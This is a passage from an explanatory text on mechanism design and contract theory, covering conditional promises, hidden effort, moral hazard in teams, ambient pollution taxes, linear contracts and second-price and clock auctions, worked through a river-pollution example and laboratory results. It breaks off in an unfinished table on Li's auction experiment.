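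Under this rule, Ann and Bob are in equilibrium when each promises the other 2 and both contribute. If Ann promised more, she would be giving money away. If she promised only 1.5, Bob would gain by not contributing when she did, and she could end up with 1 instead of 2.

Varian's general version also covers actions that vary in amount. Suppose a dairy tips slurry into the river upstream of a vegetable farm, and each tonne causes damage worth 4. Both businesses know this, but the regulator does not. Each business names a price per tonne. The dairy pays a tax at the price the farm named, and the farm receives compensation at the price the dairy named. The dairy also pays a penalty if the two prices differ, so it names the price it expects the farm to name.

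If both planned to name 6, the farm would make a profit of 2 on every tonne of slurry. It would then want more slurry, so it would name a lower price to cut the dairy's tax. If both planned to name 2, the farm would lose 2 on every tonne and would name a higher price so that the dairy tipped less. A price of 4 is the only one that neither wants to change. At that price, the dairy tips only the slurry that would cost it more than 4 a tonne to dispose of elsewhere, which is the efficient amount. The regulator doesn't need to know how much damage the slurry does to make the dairy pay the right price.

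This reasoning holds only if both businesses know the damage and look ahead. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient, but there are many other Nash equilibria, since any price can be part of one if both businesses name it and the farm takes the amount of slurry as fixed. The two could also collude. If the dairy names a high price and the farm a low one, the regulator pays out more than it collects. A steep enough penalty for naming different prices prevents this.

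Someone also has to enforce the restriction on promises. Jackson and Wilkie point out that donors in practice offer to match *any* contributions, which is hardly more complicated than offering to match only other people's. If the players can write that kind of contract in private, they have a reason to do so, and the mechanism stops working.

### Giving everyone a right to reject

A different remedy is to let the players promise what they like but allow each of them to refuse the result. Geffner and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a game in which Ann and Bob each either stay with the present arrangement or switch to a new one:

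| | Bob stays | Bob switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Ann switches | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Staying is dominant for Bob, so both stay and get nothing, although switching together would produce 7 in total. Ann would gain enough from that to compensate Bob, but she has no reason to be generous. If she promises him just over 1 for switching with her, he gets slightly more than −2 when they both switch and −2 when only she does. So if he expects her to switch, he will switch too, and he ends up worse off than he would have been without any promises.

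Now suppose that after the promises both players vote on whether to keep them, and a single vote against cancels them all. Ann promises Bob 6 if both switch, which would leave her with 4 and Bob with 3. Both vote to keep the promise, and both switch. If Ann promises anything else, both vote against it and stay, so offering less would get her 0 instead of 4. Geffner and colleagues say that the same construction works in any finite game. It can support any division of the highest attainable welfare that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

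The right to reject has to cover the whole package. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, first lets each player refuse individual payments, and shows that this fails to get both Ann and Bob to contribute in the shared-good game. Suppose they have found promises under which both contribute. They have 4 to divide, so one of them, say Ann, gets no more than 2. She can refuse everything Bob offers her and promise him 1.5 if he contributes and she does not. She then prefers not to contribute, Bob contributes for a net gain of 0.5, and Ann gets 2.5 instead of at most 2.

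Yamada finds that efficient outcomes become possible again, for any number of players, when one refusal cancels every payment and players can base their acceptance on the full set of offers. The result still holds if nobody may promise more in an outcome than her own payoff there, provided that the original game has an equilibrium in which nobody loses. This limit on promises would also block Ann's threat in Chicken, where she promised 20 on an outcome that paid her only 1.

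People who negotiate in turn can get a similar safeguard by making offers conditional on one another. Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, give an example in which two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Neither wants to make the first offer. To make cooperation worthwhile for a partner who expects her to defect, Ann would have to pay more than 3, which would leave her with less than 2. So she offers to pay Bob 3 for cooperating on condition that he promises her the same. If he refuses, neither owes anything. If he accepts, the payoffs become:

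| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Ann defects | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |

Each player now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, and no worse if the other defects. But both may still defect, because a player who expects the other to defect expects to get 3 whether it cooperates or not.

A veto over the whole package has a similar weakness. If Ann and Bob each expect the other to vote against every contract, neither loses anything by doing the same, so no contract passes. The veto also doesn't settle how they should divide the 7. Geffner and colleagues' main objection is that players usually can't cancel one another's binding promises. Bob can refuse Ann's money, but he may not be able to stop her from posting a bond with somebody else.

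### Making promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues therefore propose a procedure without a veto. In each round, the players make binding promises to pay one another or to destroy money, and the total promised for any outcome can't exceed a small cap. Everyone sees the promises and votes on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, the promises made so far stand and the players choose their actions.

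In the game of staying or switching, suppose the cap is 1. Ann promises Bob 1 if both switch, and repeats this in each of the next five rounds. The payoffs from switching together change as follows:

(10, −3) → (9, −2) → (8, −1) → (7, 0) → (6, 1) → (5, 2) → (4, 3).

They then stop and switch. If either does anything unexpected along the way, they end the promises at once and both stay, which gives them 0.

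The cap makes this threat work. When both players stay, either would lose 2 by switching alone. A player who cheats gets only one round of promises before the other ends the process, and promises worth 1 can't make up for a loss of 2. So both staying remains an equilibrium after any single deviation. With unlimited promises, Ann could have destroyed that equilibrium in one move, as she did in Chicken.

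In general, the procedure can support any division of the highest attainable welfare that gives each player strictly more than an existing equilibrium does, if the cap is small enough and the equilibrium survives slight changes in the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Both players get 5 in the existing equilibrium, but the first player would also get exactly 5 from another action. Both would like to move to an outcome that gives them 6 each. The first player can instead promise to destroy a tiny amount of her own payoff in the old equilibrium, which makes the other action dominant. She then gets 9 and her partner gets 2. A smaller cap doesn't help, because any loss, however small, has this effect.

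Even when the conditions hold, the threat behind the procedure is less convincing than it looks in the proof. Suppose Ann stops after four rounds, when switching would give her 6 and Bob 1. Both are then supposed to stay and get nothing, to punish Ann for stopping. Each is willing to stay if the other does, so subgame perfection allows the threat. But switching together is now also an equilibrium, and it is better for both. If they could talk before choosing, they might well agree to switch, since Bob would get 1 instead of nothing.

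Other bad outcomes are still possible. The players may stop before anyone promises anything, which leaves them where they started. Geffner and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't guarantee people will find the efficient equilibrium, and that players may disagree about how to share the gains. They suggest agreeing on a default in advance, such as an equal split. They also argue that any new inefficient equilibria can't be far from the original ones, because each player can end the process after the first small round of promises. The players also need somebody to enforce the cap, since Ann would still benefit from one large promise made outside the procedure.

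### What people do in the laboratory

When only one person's choice affects the outcome, people in experiments mostly bargain as Coase expected. Charness and colleagues cite studies by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) and Harrison and McKee (1985), in which one participant chose a lottery that affected both, and the two could agree on a side payment first. The pairs generally reached the efficient choice.

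James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first experiment on the compensation mechanism in a Prisoner's Dilemma in 1999. Mutual cooperation paid the first player 6 and the second 7, while mutual defection paid them 3 and 4. If only one player defected, the defector got 9 (the first player) or 11 (the second), and the other got nothing. Participants first played this game as it was, and later played a version in which each could promise to pay the other for cooperating. In theory, the first player should promise 4 and the second 3, because the other player would gain that much by defecting from mutual cooperation. These promises make both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If each promises 1 more, cooperation becomes dominant for both, and the extra payments cancel out when both cooperate.

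Charness and colleagues report that the cooperation rate in this experiment rose from 26% to 50%. That is a large improvement, but in theory everyone should cooperate.

Charness and colleagues then ran a larger test, published in 2007. They held nine sessions with 16 people each at the University of California, Santa Barbara, using three Prisoner's Dilemmas. For each game, two sessions allowed promises and a third did not. Everyone played 25 periods within a fixed group of four, so that groups could not influence one another. Depending on the game, participants cooperated 43% to 68% of the time when they could make promises and 11% to 18% of the time when they could not.

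They deliberately chose games in which good promises did not make cooperation dominant. In one, mutual cooperation paid 40 to the first player and 52 to the second. If the first promised 12 and the second promised 16, the payoffs changed like this:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the promises* | | |
| First player cooperates | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| First player defects | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |
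| *After the promises* | | |
| First player cooperates | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| First player defects | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but so does mutual defection, which a player who looks far enough ahead can rule out. If the second player expected both to defect, he could promise 21 instead. Cooperation would then be dominant for the first player, and the second player would get at least 39 instead of 24. Charness and colleagues doubted that many participants would reason this way, and expected less cooperation than in Andreoni and Varian's game. The cooperation rates were roughly similar, although the experiments used different payoffs and can't be compared closely.

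In both experiments, participants could promise money only for the other player's cooperation. The results therefore support Varian's restricted contracts, but they don't show whether people would discover Ann's trick of tying payments to her own contribution if allowed to. The experimenters also made sure everyone paid what they had promised.

The terms of the promises affected how often people cooperated, even among promises that should all have worked in theory. Mutual cooperation was most common when the two promises were equal. Promises that narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs from cooperating worked better than promises that widened it. For example, promises of 12 and 16 narrow the gap from 12 to 4.

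## Paying for results when effort is hidden

The promises in those experiments worked because everyone could see who had cooperated. Often, though, the only evidence of whether someone cooperated is the result. Suppose a town below the farms hires a contractor to clean the river. The work costs him 6, and he gains nothing from cleaner water. Nobody can watch him work, but at the end of the year a gauge shows whether the water is clean. The chance of clean water is 0.9 if he does the work and 0.3 if he doesn't, because the river sometimes clears on its own.

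### What hidden effort costs the payer

A fixed fee gives the contractor no reason to work, since he gets it either way. The town can instead pay him a bonus b when the water is clean. He then expects 0.9b − 6 if he works and 0.3b if he doesn't, so he works when

0.9b − 6 ≥ 0.3b, or b ≥ 10.

At b = 10 he is indifferent between working and not working, and economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the payer wants. His expected pay is 9, which is 3 more than the work costs him. Economists call this surplus a *rent*. He gets it because he could do nothing and still expect 3 from good luck, so working has to leave him at least as well off. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q, the bonus must be c/(q − p) and the rent is pc/(q − p).

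The rent also depends on limited liability. If the contractor had cash, the town could pay him 7 after a clean year and charge him 3 after a dirty one. The difference would still be 10, so he would still work, but his expected pay would be 6.

Rent leads the payer to buy too little effort. If clean water is worth V to the town, the work adds 0.6V on average at a cost of 6, so it is efficient when V exceeds 10. But the town has to pay 9 for it, so it buys the work only when V exceeds 15. At V = 12, the town doesn't buy the work, even though it would add 7.2 in value at a cost of 6.

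*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) sets out the same model for any number of actions and outcomes. A contract specifies a non-negative payment for each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. The contract therefore affects total welfare as well as how it is divided.

### The cost of risk

Charging the contractor in dirty years removes the rent but exposes him to bad luck. Most people are *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a certain income to an uncertain one with the same average. Holmström points out that the payer bears the cost of this risk, because the agent won't take the job unless the pay makes up for it.

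To see how large the cost is, suppose the contractor's satisfaction is the square root of his pay, the work costs him 1.2 units of satisfaction, and another job would give him 1.6 units. If the town could see the work, it could pay a fixed wage of 7.84, since √7.84 − 1.2 = 1.6. When it can't, the cheapest contract that gets the work done pays 9 after a clean year and 1 after a dirty one:

- with the work, he expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 − 1.2 = 1.6;
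- without it, he expects 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

The average payment is now 8.2. The contractor is no better off than he would be with the fixed wage, so the extra 0.36 is a loss that benefits nobody, unlike a rent, which goes to someone. This loss grows as luck plays a larger part in the results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) therefore recommends leaning towards fixed salaries in risky industries and towards performance pay in stable ones.

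But hidden effort costs the payer nothing extra if luck plays no part, or if the agent doesn't mind risk and can in effect buy the whole project for a fixed fee. The same is true if shirking sometimes leads to a result that honest work never could. For example, if a gauge never goes above 5 when the contractor has done the work, a reading of 6 proves that he hasn't. A harsh enough penalty for such readings will make him work, and then he will never have to pay it.

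When the evidence is less clear, the best contract for inducing high effort rather than low satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here s(x) is the pay after result x, and u′ is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of money at that level of pay. The probabilities of x with low and high effort are f_L(x) and f_H(x). The constant λ is just large enough for the agent to accept the job, and μ is just large enough to make him choose high effort. The left side rises with pay, so the agent should earn more after results that are more typical of high effort.

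In the example, λ is 5.6 and μ is 0.6. Clean water is three times as likely with the work as without it, so the pay rises from 7.84 to 9. Dirty water is seven times as likely without the work as with it, so the pay falls to 1. Holmström finds it surprising that the payer should weigh the evidence like a statistician, because the payer already knows that the agent will work under this contract.

### Which measurements belong in a contract

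In 1979, Holmström and Steven Shavell independently derived the *informativeness principle*, which states that an additional measurement improves a contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the existing measurements don't. A measurement can meet this condition even if the agent has no control over it.

A rain gauge is an example. Suppose half of all years are stormy, and the chance of clean water depends on the weather as follows:

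| | With the work | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry year | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Stormy year | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The chance of clean water still averages 0.9 with the work and 0.3 without it. The work doubles that chance in a dry year and multiplies it by eight in a stormy year. If the contractor has no cash and cares only about his average pay, as at the start, the town should pay him only for clean water in stormy years. The bonus has to be about 17.1, but he collects it in 40% of years, so his expected pay falls from 9 to about 6.9. The town now buys the work whenever V exceeds about 11.4, instead of 15.

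The principle also implies that a contract should ignore anything that gives no information about effort. Holmström's example is burglary insurance for someone whose precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes. The policyholder should pay a fixed deductible, to give them a reason to take precautions, and the insurer should pay the rest of the loss, however large, because its size gives no further information about the precautions.

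Actual contracts often ignore the principle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences argues that a manager's pay should depend on her firm's share price relative to those of similar firms, so that she isn't rewarded for general good fortune. But VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* notes that chief executives' bonuses often lack this adjustment, so an oil executive profits when the oil price rises. It cites Bertrand and Mullainathan, who blame poor governance. Holmström is more forgiving, because he thinks that removing the whole effect of oil prices would distort the executive's investment decisions, and that ranking people who work together may discourage them from helping each other or lead them to collude.

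### Why a team cannot police itself with its own money

With three farms instead of one contractor, hidden effort is a problem even if luck plays no part. Suppose the gauge shows exactly how many stretches are clean but not which ones. Holmström studied this kind of situation in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), and his main result is easy to prove in the river example.

Let tᵢ(k) be the transfer that farm i receives when k stretches are clean. If all three farms clean, farm i gets 6 + tᵢ(3). If it alone stops, it gets 8 + tᵢ(2). It will keep cleaning only if

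tᵢ(3) − tᵢ(2) ≥ 2.

Since the gauge can't show which farm stopped cleaning, this has to hold for all three farms. Adding the three conditions together shows that the farms' total transfers must be at least 6 lower when two stretches are clean than when three are. Budget balance requires both totals to be zero, so no budget-balanced scheme can keep all three farms cleaning. The fine for visibly dirty stretches avoided this problem because only the farm that stopped cleaning had to lose money.

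In Holmström's version, the members of a team share the revenue they produce. Suppose one member of a team of n reduces his effort from the efficient level just enough to lower revenue by 1. This saves him about 1 in effort, so his pay must fall by about 1 to deter him. Because nobody knows who slacked off, everyone's pay must fall by that much, or about n in total. But the team has only 1 less to share, so no way of sharing the revenue can deter every member from slacking off. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof, which works even for sharing rules with sudden jumps.

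The farms could get two stretches cleaned if farm 3 agreed not to clean and instead collected penalties from the other two. For example, farms 1 and 2 could each agree to pay farm 3 a penalty of 3 whenever fewer than two stretches were clean. Under that agreement, both would clean. Holmström saw collecting such penalties as a role for the owner of a firm, and as a reason why firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers may do better than partnerships.

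### The group penalty

To get all three stretches clean, the money has to go to somebody outside the group. Suppose each farm pays 3 to an outsider if any stretch is dirty. A farm's payoffs are then:

| | Neither neighbour cleans | One neighbour cleans | Both neighbours clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm cleans | −5 | −1 | 6 |
| The farm does not clean | −3 | 1 | 5 |

A farm whose neighbours both clean will now clean too. The penalty must be at least 2 each, or 6 in total, though nobody pays it in equilibrium.

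The left column shows that nobody cleaning is also an equilibrium, as it was with the bonus paid to each farm only if all three clean. Here, that equilibrium leaves each farm with −3, compared with 0 without the scheme.

The threat may not be credible either. Once a stretch is dirty, the farms would all rather cancel the contract than give away 9, and if they expect to cancel it, the penalty deters nobody. An outsider with a legal right to the money would object to cancelling, but he also profits when a stretch is dirty. He could pay one farm 1.5 to leave its stretch dirty. The farm would get 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 instead of 6, and he would collect 9.

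Some schemes keep all the money within the team. Rasmusen (1987), replying to Holmström, proposed such contracts for risk-averse teams. On the river, if any stretch is dirty, a lottery could pick two farms to pay a large sum to the third. The lottery costs each farm nothing on average, but a farm that dislikes risk will clean its stretch to avoid the gamble.

Better information also helps, even when imperfect. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a noisy ranking of the members' efforts can solve the team problem. Suppose that when one stretch is dirty, an inspector names the right farm with probability p, and otherwise names one of the other two. The named farm pays f, which its neighbours divide. A guilty farm loses f when the inspector is right and gains f/2 when he is wrong, so it will clean if f exceeds 4/(3p − 1). If he guesses at random, p is 1/3 and no fine is large enough. If he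 is right half the time, any fine above 8 works.

### Taxing everyone for the state of the river

Regulators face the team problem when pollution runs off many fields into the same water. In a 1985 paper that became a journal article in 1988, Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied Holmström's idea to it. Each farm pays according to the total pollution x in the water, compared with a target x̄:

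T(x) = t(x − x̄) + k if x is above the target, and t(x − x̄) if it is not.

The first part is a tax that becomes a subsidy when the water is cleaner than the target. The second part, k, is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Other economists later called these charges *ambient taxes*. Either part alone can induce the efficient amount of abatement, even when the weather also affects x.

A tax proportional to the pollution avoids the bad equilibrium. If every farm on the river pays 3 for each dirty stretch, including the other farms' stretches, a farm saves 3 by cleaning its own, at a net cost of 2. Cleaning is therefore the dominant strategy, so all three farms clean and nobody pays the tax. But the tax is large if something goes wrong, since each farm owes 9 when all three stretches are dirty.

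Under a fixed penalty, farms can be fined because of bad weather even if they all clean. Suppose the river meets its target with probability 0.9 if all three farms clean and 0.7 if one of them stops. Stopping saves a farm 2 but raises its chance of a penalty by 0.2, so the penalty must exceed 10 to deter it. When all three clean, each will still pay that penalty about one year in ten. Segerson points out that with subsidies, the government could instead pay out far more than the improvement in the water is worth, because every farm receives credit for all of it. She suggests combining a smaller tax and subsidy with a penalty.

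The scheme is attractive because nobody has to inspect the farms. Each farmer can use whatever method is cheapest on his own land, and he has a reason not to spread fertiliser just before a storm. To set the rates, however, the regulator needs to know what abatement costs each farm and how it affects the water, which requires a model of the watershed. Farmers can also decline a contract, but they can avoid the tax only by giving up farming. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied the tax as a threat behind a voluntary programme, and found that whether the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium depends on the tax's design and whether it can apply retroactively.

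### Group incentives in the laboratory

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1997) compared several of these schemes in experiments with 408 students at New York University. In the group schemes, students worked in anonymous teams of six. Each chose an effort e between 0 and 100, at a cost of e²/100. The team's output was the sum of the efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit sold for 1.5. Students saw the team's output but not one another's efforts. The efficient effort was 75, but a student who received a sixth of the revenue did best by choosing 12.5, whatever the others did.

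Most students played 25 rounds of equal revenue sharing and then 25 rounds of another scheme, though some groups played them in the opposite order. Under one alternative, a group target, the team shared its revenue if it reached 675, the efficient level, and otherwise each member got almost nothing. Under another, a contest, the team with the lower output paid the other team 360. The researchers also tested individual inspection, in which a student caught working below 75 received 18.75 instead of 112.5.

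| Scheme | Effort in theory | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | 12.5 | Average effort fell from about 35 to 19 over 25 rounds |
| Group target | 75 | Output tended to collapse after repeated failures |
| Competing teams | 75 | Higher average output than under any target |
| Inspection with probability 0.7 | 75 | Median effort was about 75 |
| Inspection with probability 0.3 | 0 | Median effort was close to 0, but sometimes higher among students new to inspection |

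The group target failed for much the same reason as the group penalty on the river. Working is pointless for a student who expects the others to fall short. The target also paid poorly. Even if everyone chose 75, bad luck would make the team miss the target about half the time, and the researchers calculated that a student would earn only 3.5 per round on average. Equal sharing at the low effort of 12.5 paid 17.2. Nalbantian and Schotter tried lower targets and removed the randomness, but competing teams still did better.

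Competition gets around Holmström's result because comparing the two teams' outputs shows which team did worse. The money that team loses can then go to the other team instead of leaving the experiment. The competing teams' output was still well below the efficient level of 450.

Teams that had first spent 25 rounds sharing revenue put in less effort under the next scheme than teams that started with that scheme. But students shirked under revenue sharing whatever they had done before. The inspection results are less reliable because they come from only 30 people. The students also couldn't talk to or pressure one another, as colleagues can, so real teams may do better.

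Competition doesn't always help in real workplaces. *Team Incentives*, a field experiment in a firm, found that publishing team rankings reduced average productivity by 14%, while a tournament with cash prizes raised it by 24%. The rankings hurt only the least productive teams, and the prizes helped only the most productive ones. Both schemes made workers more likely to choose teammates of similar ability instead of their friends, and the study suggests that some teams lost the extra effort people make when they work with friends.

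### When only part of the job is measurable

The models so far give each agent one task, and they can't explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) argues that they do so because most jobs involve several tasks, some of which are harder to measure than others.

Suppose the town's contractor divides his time between cleaning the river's bank, which anyone can see, and its bed, which is hidden. The value of his work is the number of days he spends on the bank times the number he spends on the bed, because a clean bank is useless if the bed is dirty. He takes enough pride in his work to put in 6 days for a fixed wage, and he splits them evenly, so the value is 3 × 3 = 9. If the town adds a bonus for each day's progress on the bank, he works 10 days but spends them all on the bank. The value falls to 10 × 0 = 0, even though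 he works more and the town measures the bank perfectly.

Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Holmström cites the Wells Fargo scandal, in which sales bonuses led some managers to open phony accounts. Customers who pay an AI service by the token (a word or part of a word) have a similar problem. They pay for length, which is easy to count, so longer answers benefit a provider that cares only about revenue, even if the answers are no better.

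One solution is to weaken the incentives or drop them. This works only if the agent will do some of the job without a bonus, as the contractor does. Any other agent would do nothing if paid a fixed wage.

The town could also measure the bed. The reward for a day on the bed would then have to match the reward for a day on the bank, or he would still neglect one of them. If the measure of the bed is very noisy, a large bonus based on it exposes him to a lot of risk, so the town may have to keep both bonuses small. Or it could split the job between two contractors, paying one by results for the bank and the other a fixed wage for the bed.

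### Paying a fixed share

The best contract in Holmström's model depends on exactly how likely each result is under each action, which a payer rarely knows. Many real contracts, such as a salesman's commission, are much simpler. A *linear contract* gives the agent a fixed share α of the result's value. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll gave a reason to use one when the payer knows only some of the agent's possible actions.

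Suppose the town knows that the contractor can produce a result worth 24 at a cost of 6. It offers him half. He can get 12 − 6 = 6 in this way, so he will choose a different action only if it gives him at least as much. His half of the result must then be worth at least 6, and so must the town's half. In general, if the known action produces R at a cost of c, a share α guarantees the payer at least

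(1 − α)(R − c/α),

which is highest when α = √(c/R), or one half here. Carroll proved that no other kind of contract can guarantee more.

Under a linear contract, the contractor can't do well unless the payer does too. A badly chosen bonus offers no such protection. Suppose the town pays 12 for any result worth at least 12. The known action still gives the contractor 6, but if he discovers a free way to produce exactly 12, he will use it and leave the town with nothing.

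To get this protection, the payer may give away more than necessary. If the town were sure that the contractor had no other way to do the work, it could pay him 6 for a result of 24 and keep 18 instead of 12. A linear contract also doesn't solve the multitask problem if the result leaves out part of what the payer values, because the agent's share then doesn't reward work on that part.

### Many actions and many agents

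Even a linear contract can be difficult to get right when the agent can combine many actions. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives an example with three actions, any of which the agent can add to the others. A successful project is worth 1. The actions raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and they cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. He takes an action when his share of the added value covers its cost:

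| Agent's share | Actions he takes | Chance of success | Payer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | First | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | First and second | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | All three | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The payer offers one half, although welfare would be highest with all three actions. Limited liability caused the same underprovision on the river.

With 20 actions there are more than a million combinations, so the payer can't check them all. Feldman describes a faster search for the shares at which the agent switches from one combination to another. It finds the agent's choices at a low share and a high one, calculates the share at which he would be indifferent between those choices, and checks what he would choose there. If he would choose something else, the search repeats on each side. The search works well when the actions interact in a way that satisfies a condition called *gross substitutes*,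 which lets the agent find his best combination by adding one action at a time. In harder cases, researchers look for contracts that provably come within some factor of the best one.

Adding agents brings back free riding. Suppose a town has a 0.5 chance of clean water if one contractor works, a 0.7 chance if two work, and no chance if neither does. Working costs each contractor 6. A contractor working alone needs a bonus of 12 for clean water, so the town expects to pay 6. When both work, the chance falls by only 0.2 if one stops, so each needs a bonus of 30, and the town expects to pay 0.7 × 60 = 42. Hiring the second contractor is efficient if clean water is worth more than 30, but the town won't do it unless the water is worth more than 180.

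Dütting and colleagues expect such calculations to matter more as people delegate work to AI agents. These agents may have very many possible actions, but they may also be closer than people to the perfectly rational agent the theory assumes.

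## Auctions that buy effort or sell permits

When the town hired a contractor, it knew what the work would cost him. Suppose instead that it can hire any one of the three farms to clean a stretch of the river. The job would cost the farms 6, 8 and 11, and each farm knows only its own cost. The stretch is downstream of all three, so none of them gains from the cleaner water. The town wants the farm with the lowest cost to do the job, but it has to find out which farm that is.

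### Paying the second-lowest bid

In a *second-price auction*, each farm submits a sealed bid. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the town pays it the second-lowest bid. If the farms bid their true costs, the farm with a cost of 6 wins and receives 8. Economists also call it a Vickrey auction, although stamp collectors were using the selling version by 1893. Vickrey argued that it could allocate goods and contracts better, and might cost the auctioneer less than expected.

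Bidding the true cost is a dominant strategy. To prove it, take a farm with cost c and let m be the lowest bid among its rivals. The farm's bid determines only whether it wins. If it wins, it receives m, so its profit is m − c.

- Suppose it bids b, which is more than c. If m is above b, it wins with either bid and earns the same. If m is below c, it loses with either bid. The two bids differ only when m lies between c and b. The farm then misses a job that would have earned it m − c.
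- Suppose it bids b, which is less than c. This changes the result only when m lies between b and c. The farm then wins a job that pays less than it costs, and loses c − m. An honest bid would have left it with 0.

Ties don't change the argument. For the farm with a cost of 6, the profits look like this:

| Lowest rival bid | It bids 4 | It bids 6 | It bids 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
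| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The honest bid is never worse than the others in any row.

The town pays 8 for work that costs 6, so the winner gets a rent of 2 for its private information. Competition reduces this rent. If a fourth farm could do the job for 7, the town would pay only 7. The price is also the cost the town would have to cover if the winning farm didn't exist. This idea extends to more complicated decisions, such as choosing a shared project.

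The town can also set a ceiling on the price. If the clean stretch is worth 10 to the town, a ceiling of 10 keeps it from overpaying, and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy. A ceiling of 7 would save the town 1 here, but if the cheapest farm's cost had been 7.5, the town would have gone without a clean stretch worth 10.

Despite these advantages, sealed-bid second-price auctions are rare in practice, according to *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023). One reason may be a lack of trust. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) points out that bidders have to believe the auctioneer will follow the rules once the bids are in. The town could open the envelopes, invent a bid of 6.5 and save 1.5. The farms can also cheat by forming a bidding ring and agreeing to bid high.

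### Paying the winner its own bid

In a *pay-as-bid* auction, the winner is paid what it bid. A farm that bids its true cost makes no profit even if it wins, so farms add a margin. A larger margin increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely, and the best margin depends on what the farm expects its rivals to bid.

Suppose each farm thinks its rivals' costs could be anything from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a farm with cost c bids

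c + (12 − c)/3.

A farm with a cost of 6 therefore bids 8. It wins when both rivals' costs are above 6, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected profit is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. A bid of 7 would win 39% of the time but earn only 1, for an expected profit of 0.39. A bid of 9 would earn 3 but win only 14% of the time, for an expected profit of 0.42.

The other two farms bid about 9.3 and 11.3, so the farm with a cost of 6 wins and the town pays 8, as in the second-price auction. The exact match is a coincidence, but the town pays the same on average in both formats. This is an example of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Klemperer (1999) covers in a survey of auction theory. The theorem requires, among other things, that bidders don't mind risk and that their costs are independent draws from the same range.

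The theorem also assumes that the bidders have worked out the equilibrium. If the farm with a cost of 6 wrongly believes that its rivals have high costs, it may bid 10. The farm with a cost of 8 then wins with its bid of 9.3, and the job is done at a cost of 8 instead of 6. In a second-price auction, a farm doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid and has no reason to spend money finding out.

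### Letting the price fall

The town can get the second-price result without envelopes. It starts by offering 15 for the job and lowers the price step by step. At each price, every remaining farm decides whether to stay or leave for good. The farm with a cost of 11 leaves at 11, the farm with a cost of 8 leaves at 8, and the last farm gets the job for 8. This is a *descending clock auction*. When someone is selling an object, the price rises instead.

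Leaving a clock auction when the price reaches your cost is the same plan as bidding your cost in a sealed envelope, but people make fewer mistakes with the clock. Li (2017) offers an explanation in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, wherever it first departs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

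The farm with a cost of 6 doesn't need to think about its rivals when the price is 9 or when it has fallen to 5. At 9, leaving gives it 0, while staying and planning to leave at 6 gives it at least 0. At 5, leaving gives it 0 and staying gives it at most 0, because the price never rises again.

Sealed bids fail this test. A bid of 5 might win the job at a price of 15, for a profit of 9, while an honest bid of 6 might lose and earn nothing. To see that 5 is the worse bid, the farm has to hold its rivals' bids fixed and compare the two results case by case, as in the proof. Li shows that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone could recognise it as dominant by knowing only which results each choice might lead to, without being able to compare those results case by case.

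Li also proves that the farm needs to trust the town less in the clock auction than in the sealed one. Even if the town secretly pretends that a rival is still in the clock auction, to push the price down, the farm's best plan is still to stay until the price reaches 6. In the sealed auction, a farm that expects the town to invent a bid just above its own should bid above its cost, as it would in a pay-as-bid auction.

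Li finds that when each bidder either gets the job or doesn't, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, although the price can differ between bidders. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) adds that no group of bidders can all gain by departing from honest play together, at least if they can't pay one another.

### Clocks and sealed bids in the laboratory

Li tested the theory on 144 students at Ohio State University, who bid in groups of four for a money prize. Each student knew what the prize was worth to him. Eighteen groups played ten rounds with sealed second-price bids, and the other eighteen used a rising clock. All the groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount on top of the bid. Li used this version to test whether clocks help only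 because people have seen auctions before.

If everyone bids honestly, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. The average gap between the two was:

| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
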